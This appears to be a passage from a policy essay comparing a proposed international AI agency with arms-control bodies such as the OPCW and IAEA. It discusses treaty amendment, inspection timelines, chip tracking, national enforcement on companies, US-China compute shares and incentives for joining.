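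Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can update its list of banned chemicals without ratifying a new treaty. In November 2019 they added the Novichok family of nerve agents, one of which attackers had used in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The change took effect in June 2020. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which governments coordinate controls on exports of arms and sensitive technology, can also change its lists without a treaty, but only by consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that Russia has held up changes since it invaded Ukraine. A quick amendment procedure is of little use if any member can block it, so the majority vote in the ISIA draft matters at least as much as the speed of its procedure.

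A crisis can also lead rival governments to cooperate relatively quickly. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 as an example. Within ten months, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. But they left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on inspections. A hurried AI agreement would probably have a similar gap, and might cover only things that governments can already see, such as very large data centres.

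Inspections can start much sooner if an agency already exists. In 1991 the IAEA began work in Iraq about six weeks after the Security Council ordered the inspections. This is a good argument for founding a small AI agency and testing its methods before governments agree on any limits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly argues for starting early on chip tracking and on data centres that rival states can both trust.

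Counters inside chips would take longest. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and another 4 years before enough chips had them. The total of five and a half to eight years is about as long as the IAEA took to start inspecting. By then, more companies and countries might be making advanced chips, which would make it harder to track each chip from the factory.

### How would the rules reach private companies?

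Governments ran the first nuclear weapons programmes, whereas private companies develop most frontier AI models, a difference that Hausenloy and Dennis, and Zaidi and Dafoe, consider important. But treaties already reach private companies through national law. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must pass laws that apply it to their companies, and each has a national authority to deal with the OPCW. OPCW inspectors visit ordinary commercial chemical plants.

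Putting a treaty into national law can take time. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but OPCW inspectors did not start visiting its chemical companies until 2000, after Congress had passed a law and officials had written the rules. The law lets the President refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention has no such exception.

Belfield would use the same approach for AI. Governments would make companies report large training runs in advance, assess the risks and open their data centres to auditors. The international agency would check whether each government was doing this properly. Auditors could also work inside the companies full time. Scher notes that regulators have kept resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

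So far, an agency would have few strong national systems to check. The European Union has binding rules for the largest models, but Ansari finds that, like the United States and Britain, it has relied on companies to report their own computing. None of the three has an independent technical way to verify the figures. The United States cancelled its federal reporting requirement in January 2025. California has since required companies to report serious incidents, but Rost notes that the requirement doesn't give the state power to stop a release. Britain's AI Security Institute can test models only with the companies' consent.

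The comparison with chemicals is also too favourable because several AI companies would have more reason to oppose a limit on training frontier models than chemical companies had to oppose the convention. The main American chemical industry association supported the convention, partly because its members did not make their money from nerve gas and wanted to avoid trade restrictions on countries that stayed out. A limit on training would affect the main business of these AI companies.

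### Does it help that so few states matter?

Few companies and countries are involved. Belfield thinks an agreement could focus on five to ten companies. He adds that each type of sensitive nuclear equipment on one international control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Gomes cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance in 2025, and China about 15 per cent.

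Two governments could therefore reach an agreement that covered about 90 per cent of this computing, without waiting for 190 others. But either could also ruin it by staying out. Without the United States, the agreement would cover only about a quarter of this computing. Without China, it could still cover 85 per cent, but the United States would be unlikely to restrict its own companies while its main rival carried on.

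Agreements between two powers also depend heavily on their relations. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces under the New START treaty of 2010, and settled disputes in a commission where both had to agree. Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty had no third party to keep the inspections going, and it expired in February 2026.

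An agency with more members might last longer, because other members would keep it running during a quarrel. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving the leading AI countries permanent seats or extra votes while still representing the rest of the world. The OPCW, like the IAEA, reserves some seats for states with advanced industries in its field. But reserved seats would not ensure that the United States and China want limits at all.

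Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. They doubt that a broad AI agreement is likely until the major powers have a similar understanding of what they would gain from restraint. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 suggests that both are worried about accidents, but it does not show that either would accept a limit on its own models.

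### What could an AI agency offer?

The IAEA's technical aid gave governments a reason to accept inspections. An AI agency could offer access to computing time, models or, as in Belfield's plan, chips. Huang suggests a fund for technology transfer and a shared pool of computing power.

An offer of computing power would attract many countries. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud services with AI chips in only 30 countries. Models would be a weaker offer, because companies give some away, and a government that can download a good model for free has little reason to accept inspectors in exchange for one. Older capabilities also soon become cheap. The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

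Some of the IAEA's aid may also have encouraged weapons programmes. An AI agency could reduce a similar risk by giving users access to chips in monitored data centres instead of handing the chips over. It could then cut off users who broke the rules, whereas the IAEA cannot take back the training it has given nuclear engineers.

However, the agency would have few chips to offer unless the countries that control the supply agreed, and the United States has preferred to make its own deals. In May 2025 it withdrew a rule that would have set worldwide conditions and caps on exports of AI chips. That August it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

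None of this would do much to attract the United States, which already has the technology. It would want assurance that China was keeping to the same limits, and China would want the same in return. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how Chinese buyers used American chips, it might also replace some of its export bans with rules on use. China would get more chips, and American companies would sell more. But this would require a reliable way to tell what a chip in another country is doing, which researchers have not yet built.
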